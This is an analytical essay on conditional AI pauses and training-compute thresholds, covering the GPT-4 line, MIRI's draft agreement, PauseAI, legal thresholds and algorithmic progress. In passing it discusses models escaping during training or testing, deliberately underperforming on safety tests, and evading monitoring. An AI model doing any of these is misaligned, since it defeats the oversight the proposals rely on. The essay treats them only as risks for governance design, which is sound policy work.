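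*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways a conditional pause might work. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions, or hire one auditor to test all their models and stop together if any model failed. In the strictest version, the law would require both the tests and the pause. Any agreement between competitors to stop work might break antitrust law, but a government ban would not have that problem.

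### Who has to prove what

Defenders of the GPT-4 line answered that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. They argued that nobody can reliably predict which systems will be very dangerous, and that a small error could let a developer build a system that seemed only potentially dangerous but was far worse. Since nobody could show that systems above GPT-4 would not be very dangerous, and the possible harm was extinction, they concluded that nobody should build them. They considered even a 1% chance of an AI escaping from the laboratory too high.

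Their opponents thought "nobody can show" was false for the next model or two. Testers had found that GPT-4 could not replicate by itself. The tests were flawed because the testers could not fine-tune the model, but better tests were possible, and the opponents saw no particular reason to expect a different result from a GPT-4.5. They also doubted that more than a tiny minority of machine learning experts would agree that such a model might be very dangerous.

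Much of this disagreement is about whether a model could do serious harm before anyone noticed it was dangerous. A conditional pause fails if the model escapes during training or testing, or if it deliberately does badly on the tests. Its supporters considered both extremely difficult, probably beyond a human in the same position, and expected a model to pass 10 of the 12 ARC tasks long before it could do either. People who expected sudden jumps in ability were less confident. They also worried that once tests showed one model to be dangerous, better algorithms might soon let another developer reach the same point with less compute.

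Setting the trigger well below the danger level would help with both worries. One of the doubters then asked how anyone could be sure that tests with a proper safety margin should not have stopped development already. The GPT-4 line probably makes the most sense as a conditional pause with a margin so wide that the condition has already been met. Its supporters and critics disagree about how wide the margin should be.

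The burden-of-proof argument also gives the line some connection to harm. In 2023, millions of people used GPT-4 without a catastrophe, and nobody had comparable experience with a stronger model. If safety has to be shown, the strongest model with a record of use is a sensible place to stop. But that record grows as companies release stronger models, so the argument does not justify keeping the line at GPT-4 forever.

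### Pausing just before the danger

If the world can pause only once, the best time is shortly before someone builds a dangerous system, because researchers could then work with the most advanced models that are still safe to study. The ideal length depends on how far behind competitors are. If the most careful developers are two years ahead of the reckless ones, they can pause for almost two years and still be first. Participants in the 2023 debate called this a "surgical" pause. The leading company could even do this alone by using its lead for safety work.

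Nobody knows when dangerous AI is about to arrive or can be certain how large the lead is. Supporters of a surgical pause recommend being very conservative about both, which means pausing earlier than seems necessary. Someone who is uncertain enough could again choose GPT-4 as the threshold, but that would give up the better research that made the surgical pause attractive.

Some campaigners added that international agreements take years, so starting negotiations only after clear signs of danger would be too late. This is a strong reason to start early, but governments could equally use that time to negotiate a conditional pause.

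### MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* makes the fullest attempt to justify a particular number. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Its draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's limit, and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upwards. Post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, could use up to 10^23 FLOP. Existing models would stay legal regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

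MIRI would prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly. Sanders and Casar's bill in the US Congress, which they summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would do this by outlawing any AI system that matches or exceeds human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That definition is closely tied to harm, but MIRI objects that people learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain, so it chose to limit compute.

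Choosing a figure was harder, and MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute is needed to train a superintelligence. The known scaling laws relate compute to loss, but researchers would still have to work out what loss corresponds to a dangerous ability. These laws also assume fixed algorithms and data, but both keep improving. MIRI calls its own limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to build a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins.

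MIRI compares AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. It had some reasons to think the danger might be close. AI companies had said they could no longer rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI did not consider the best models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense, but it set the limit well below them as a precaution.

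Uncertainty about where the danger begins could also justify a limit of 10^23 FLOP, or of zero, so MIRI needed reasons to set the number higher. It wants the world to keep the most advanced AI that is safe, and it put the monitoring threshold high enough that hobbyists and ordinary computer users would not cross it by accident. Large runs are also easier to detect, since a run of 10^26 FLOP might occupy 100,000 chips and one of 10^24 only about 1,000. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest group that could escape monitoring under the draft, would need 730 days to reach the amount of compute at which training is banned.

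These considerations narrow the threshold to a range but don't determine an exact number, and MIRI says it is not tied to its figures. One commenter on MIRI's post thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence. A single H100 can do that much computation in about 27 hours, and the commenter concluded that no sensible plan should depend on enforcing such a low limit. The cautious guesses therefore range from 10^20 FLOP to PauseAI's 10^25, a factor of 100,000.

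PauseAI has published much less reasoning about its numbers than MIRI has, but it could use most of MIRI's argument. That argument would justify choosing some strict limit under uncertainty, but not GPT-4's level specifically, which MIRI evidently thinks is too high.

### The same numbers in law

The European Union's AI Act also uses 10^25 FLOP, but with much milder consequences. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model above this figure poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity, but may still train and sell it. The European Commission can change the figure.

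American lawmakers have mostly preferred a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, about five times GPT-4's estimated compute. President Biden used it for reporting requirements in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked. It also appeared in California's vetoed SB 1047 and in SB 53, which is now law.

| Training compute | Where the figure appears | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's draft agreement | Training needs approval and monitoring |
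| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's draft agreement | Ban |
| 10^25 FLOP | PauseAI's proposal | Ban unless safety can be guaranteed |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Duties to test, report and secure the model |
| 10^26 FLOP | Biden's order (revoked), SB 1047 (vetoed), SB 53 | Reporting and other safety duties |

These legal figures are not obviously better founded than PauseAI's. Another commenter on MIRI's post suspected that politicians had chosen them for feasibility, without a safety analysis, and MIRI replied "Yep". No known model had passed 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order, so the figure exempted existing products, much as the GPT-4 line had in March 2023.

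One legal threshold is more clearly tied to a specific harm. In the same order, Biden set a limit of 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone make a weapon. PauseAI's compute limit does not distinguish between kinds of danger.

A badly placed threshold also does less damage in the EU's law than in PauseAI's proposal. If 10^25 FLOP turns out to be too low, European companies will have done some unnecessary testing, while under PauseAI's rule the world would have gone without the models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes some proposals that combine the two approaches, with duties at a lower level of compute and a ban only at a much higher one, whereas PauseAI would start its ban at the level where the EU starts requiring tests.

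## What happens to a fixed line as AI advances

PauseAI kept its compute limit at 10^25 FLOP from one version of its proposal to the next, while AI companies went far beyond it. The largest of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, xAI's Grok-3, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 46 times the limit. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP, ten times PauseAI's limit, by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 are 10 and 80 models.

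A training run of GPT-4's size is no longer a major undertaking for the biggest companies. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train the original. At the rate Lee calculated, the site performs 10^25 operations in about 15 hours. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double the monthly number by the end of 2026, and another Microsoft site to reach over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027.

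MMLU scores have risen less because they had little room to rise. The newsletter Understanding AI gives 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 a year later, after which companies mostly stopped reporting MMLU scores. Errors in the questions make it almost impossible to score much above 93% honestly. A score of 86% could still serve as a limit, but it would be hard to raise, since fewer than seven points separate GPT-4 from the ceiling.

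*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into one measure of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. It also fits a formula that estimates from these scores how long a task each model can complete. The estimates are about four minutes of human work for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5. OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5.

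### Can a rule still use the line?

GPT-4's level is clearly no longer the frontier. That alone doesn't make a rule at that level unusable, as critics often conclude, because the rule applies to models that nobody has trained yet. A city can forbid new buildings above six storeys even if its centre is already full of towers. MIRI knew that existing models exceeded 10^24 FLOP when it drafted its ban at that level. A footnote to its *Summary* of the draft mentions that developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times as much compute.

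Enforcement is a more serious problem. In March 2023 only a handful of companies could train anything above the line. MIRI's figures imply that 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would now reach 10^25 FLOP in about four months, and that such a cluster cost very roughly $30 million in 2025. Many companies and most governments could afford that. Epoch AI concluded that regulators who rely on compute thresholds would have to either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

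This makes the rule harder to enforce, but not impossible. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that a fairly small number of large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Inspectors could start there. Barnett worries about the rest, because even a small share of the world's chips may be enough for a large secret training run.

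### What the rule would do today

If governments adopted PauseAI's February 2025 text now, people could keep using the models already on sale, but companies would have to stop training new ones above the line, even ones much weaker than those already in use. Suppose a company wanted to replace its best model with a less capable one that was better at refusing dangerous requests and easier to monitor. If training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the company would first have to guarantee the new model's safety, while its customers kept using the old model, which never had to meet that standard. This could hardly have happened in 2023, because the line was then so close to the frontier.

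The text also leaves unclear whether a company could keep training an existing model. If each update counts as a new model, the company would need a guarantee even for further training to fix a dangerous fault. If updates don't count, the company could make its existing models considerably stronger. MIRI's draft deals with this by allowing a limited amount of further training.

One alternative is to freeze development at today's frontier. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. A training limit at today's frontier would block models stronger than today's best, as the GPT-4 line would, and would let companies replace their products with safer ones of similar strength. However, it would also let every developer that is behind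 catch up. The GPT-4 line would keep the number of organisations with very strong models small, which matters if dangerous abilities turn out to need only a little more than today's methods.

Governments could go further and withdraw existing models. Some staff at the AI company Conjecture argued for withdrawing GPT-4 because nobody knew what it might be able to do once people built more software around it. Withdrawing older models would remove the inconsistency of allowing a strong old model while banning a weaker new one. But Barnett considers it prohibitively difficult to verify that every copy of a model is gone. The best downloadable models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Governments cannot recall files that people have already downloaded, even if the company switches off its own service.

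### How better methods weaken a compute limit

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same ability with less compute every year. If the saving is a constant factor *g* per year, the compute needed after *t* years is:

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

Ho and colleagues estimate that *g* is about 6. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so after four years its abilities would need:

2.1 × 10^25 / 6^4 ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

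Sixteen H100 chips could do that in about 12 days. Roughly the same amount of computation would train a model with a billion parameters on 2.7 trillion tokens. A model that small would probably struggle to hold all of GPT-4's knowledge, so the figure is an illustration, not a forecast.

The estimate of *g* is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues first used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one method at several sizes, to estimate how much capability rises with compute. Then they measured how much capability had risen among leading models beyond what extra compute could explain, and converted that additional rise into an equivalent amount of compute. The result depends heavily on the first step. Llama 2 alone gives a saving of about 4 times a year, Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When they followed the most efficient models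 instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60.

| Assumed saving per year | Compute for GPT-4's abilities after four years | Time until they need less than 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 13 months |
| 3 times | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 8 months |
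| 6 times | 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 5 months |
| 9 times | 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 4 months |
| 50 times | 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP | 2 months |

A single H100 could perform the last row's 3.4 × 10^18 operations in under an hour, so a rate of 50 times a year can't have lasted for years. DeepSeek-V3 provides a rough check on the other rates. It beat GPT-4 on MMLU 21 months later with less than a sixth of the compute, which implies that the compute required fell by a factor of almost 3 a year. Even at a factor of 2 a year, a developer could have matched GPT-4 within PauseAI's compute limit by spring 2024, before PauseAI published the number.

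The formula also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones, which is often wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design might save only about a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but three quarters at 10^25. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains in its historical reconstruction, at 2023's level of compute, to two such changes. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind GPT-4, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. If most gains work this way, small runs benefit less than the table suggests, and a limit on large runs stays effective for longer.

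A fixed compute limit would slow progress without stopping it. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been gaining about 0.55 points a year on their scale, and that better methods would still add around 0.3 if compute stayed the same. That suggests the limit would remove a little under half of the yearly gain. It might remove more, because researchers need compute to find better methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the leading companies use a great deal of compute on experiments before they commit to a large training run.

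A fixed compute limit becomes too strict and too loose at the same time. It rules out models weaker than existing ones, yet lets developers build increasingly capable models below the limit. PauseAI's MMLU limit addresses the second problem in principle, but as the compute needed for a given score falls, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips.

### Anthropic's disclosure

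In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many far less. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that these included some models that advanced the frontier. backslashN noted that the total includes reinforcement learning.

A ban at 10^26 FLOP, the figure American lawmakers have preferred, would therefore have missed most of that year's Claude models. A ban at 10^25 would probably have caught more of them, though Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, thinks a regulatory threshold of 10^26 alone could miss quite capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 since June. Anthropic wants 10^25 to trigger regulation, not a ban. Still, it is odd to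 call PauseAI's figure outdated when a leading developer has just moved towards it.

The disclosure is a bigger problem for compute limits in general. backslashN pointed out that many plans for international agreements assume that inspectors can see every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, that may soon no longer be true. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than expected, so a pause could not last as long.

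Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities take. The disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models, and Nesov guessed that the strongest ones had used more than 10^26 FLOP. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the newest methods have cut that to a third, a secret project would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. These figures are guesses, but they show why a low average for Claude models is not enough to determine how much compute the more dangerous abilities take.

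### Has progress moved away from training?

One objection is that AI now improves mainly through computation at the time of use. This rests partly on the idea that, by the end of 2024, the growth of training runs had more or less paused by itself for technical and economic reasons.

OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, partly support this for the years up to 2025. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concluded that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Pretraining then began to improve rapidly again, with the acceleration that Cotra and Denain dated to February 2026. The data come from a small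 sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. If the curve is right, the claim that pretraining had stalled was reasonable in 2024 but is now out of date.

Reasoning models also depend on training, so it was misleading to treat them as an alternative to it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near doubling in the growth of capability to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which is a form of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, yet GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scored 142.5, according to 凤凰网. A ban that counted only pretraining would not have covered that improvement. PauseAI's rule could have, since it also includes expected exam scores and doesn't limit "training" to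 pretraining.

A training ban cannot stop people from running an existing model for longer or running more copies of it. Barnett suggests that doing this on a dangerous scale might require large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. But a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so control becomes far harder once a dangerous model exists. This is a good reason to regulate the use of models as well as their training, and a stronger reason to act before anyone trains a dangerous model.

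### Ways to revise the limit

**Lowering the number on a schedule** would keep the limit at roughly the same level of ability, as Barten and Meindertsma wanted in 2023. If the compute needed to reach that level fell sixfold each year, regulators would have to halve the limit about every four and a half months. Companies could at least plan around a published schedule. But after four years, the limit would be 16 times too low if the true rate were threefold, and 16 times too high if it were twelvefold. At the sixfold rate, a limit that started at 10^25 would also fall to 10^22, where MIRI's monitoring begins, in under four years. Barnett therefore thinks that governments would have to restrict some AI research as well to hold AI back for more than a few months. Those restrictions would be harder to verify than a compute limit and would interfere much more with ordinary science.

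**A limit relative to the largest run** would keep the number of regulated models manageable. Epoch AI's main forecast is that only 11 notable models in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Such a limit works well for reporting duties but poorly for a pause, because it rises whenever someone does a bigger run. A government could stop it rising by banning any run larger than the largest so far, but that would freeze training at today's frontier. A relative limit also favours efficient developers. A tenth of Grok-3's compute is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and some of the 2026 Claude models may well have used less.

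An agency with the power to change the number could respond to evidence. In MIRI's draft, a technical body updates the FLOP thresholds and may securely test new models to decide where to set them. Its director can change a key threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless a council approves it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and either could veto a decision. This is better than a fixed number if the agency is competent and the two countries agree. Otherwise, a company or government that dislikes the limit could lobby the agency to weaken it quietly, which is harder to do with a number written into a treaty.

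**Banning superintelligence itself** removes the need for a numerical threshold. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. That demand cannot go out of date the way "more powerful than GPT-4" did, and it does not restrict ordinary AI products. But, like Sanders and Casar's bill, it depends on something that inspectors can learn only after training. MIRI's draft bans superintelligence in its first article, and later articles turn the ban into compute limits that inspectors can check.

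**Limits on measured capability** attracted new interest in late 2026, when companies began discussing how to slow the frontier. One result was Pachocki's proposal for common limits based on pretraining loss. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki singles out a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's scale, where he expects new transformative abilities, though he doesn't know which. Developers would stop at an agreed limit until they reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. A loss limit automatically accounts for better pretraining methods, because a more efficient method lowers the loss even if the compute stays the same. The proposal also sets a condition for continuing that people could meet, unlike PauseAI's guarantee of safety.

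Kaplan objected that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making the model any weaker. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are much more closely related to the dangers that worry PauseAI than an exam score is. However, developers can measure most of them only after training, so they are more useful for deciding to stop before the next model than for preventing the current one.

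Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought that under any limit on individual models, companies would keep discovering better methods during the pause. Progress could then jump when the pause ended or when another country stole those methods. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose instead to cap the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable, with independent auditors checking the accounts. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. The cap would directly slow the research that weakens every compute limit, while a ban on large training runs slows it only indirectly. But auditors would have to decide what counts as capabilities research, and 15% of a fast-growing total can soon exceed all the compute a company uses for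 such research today.
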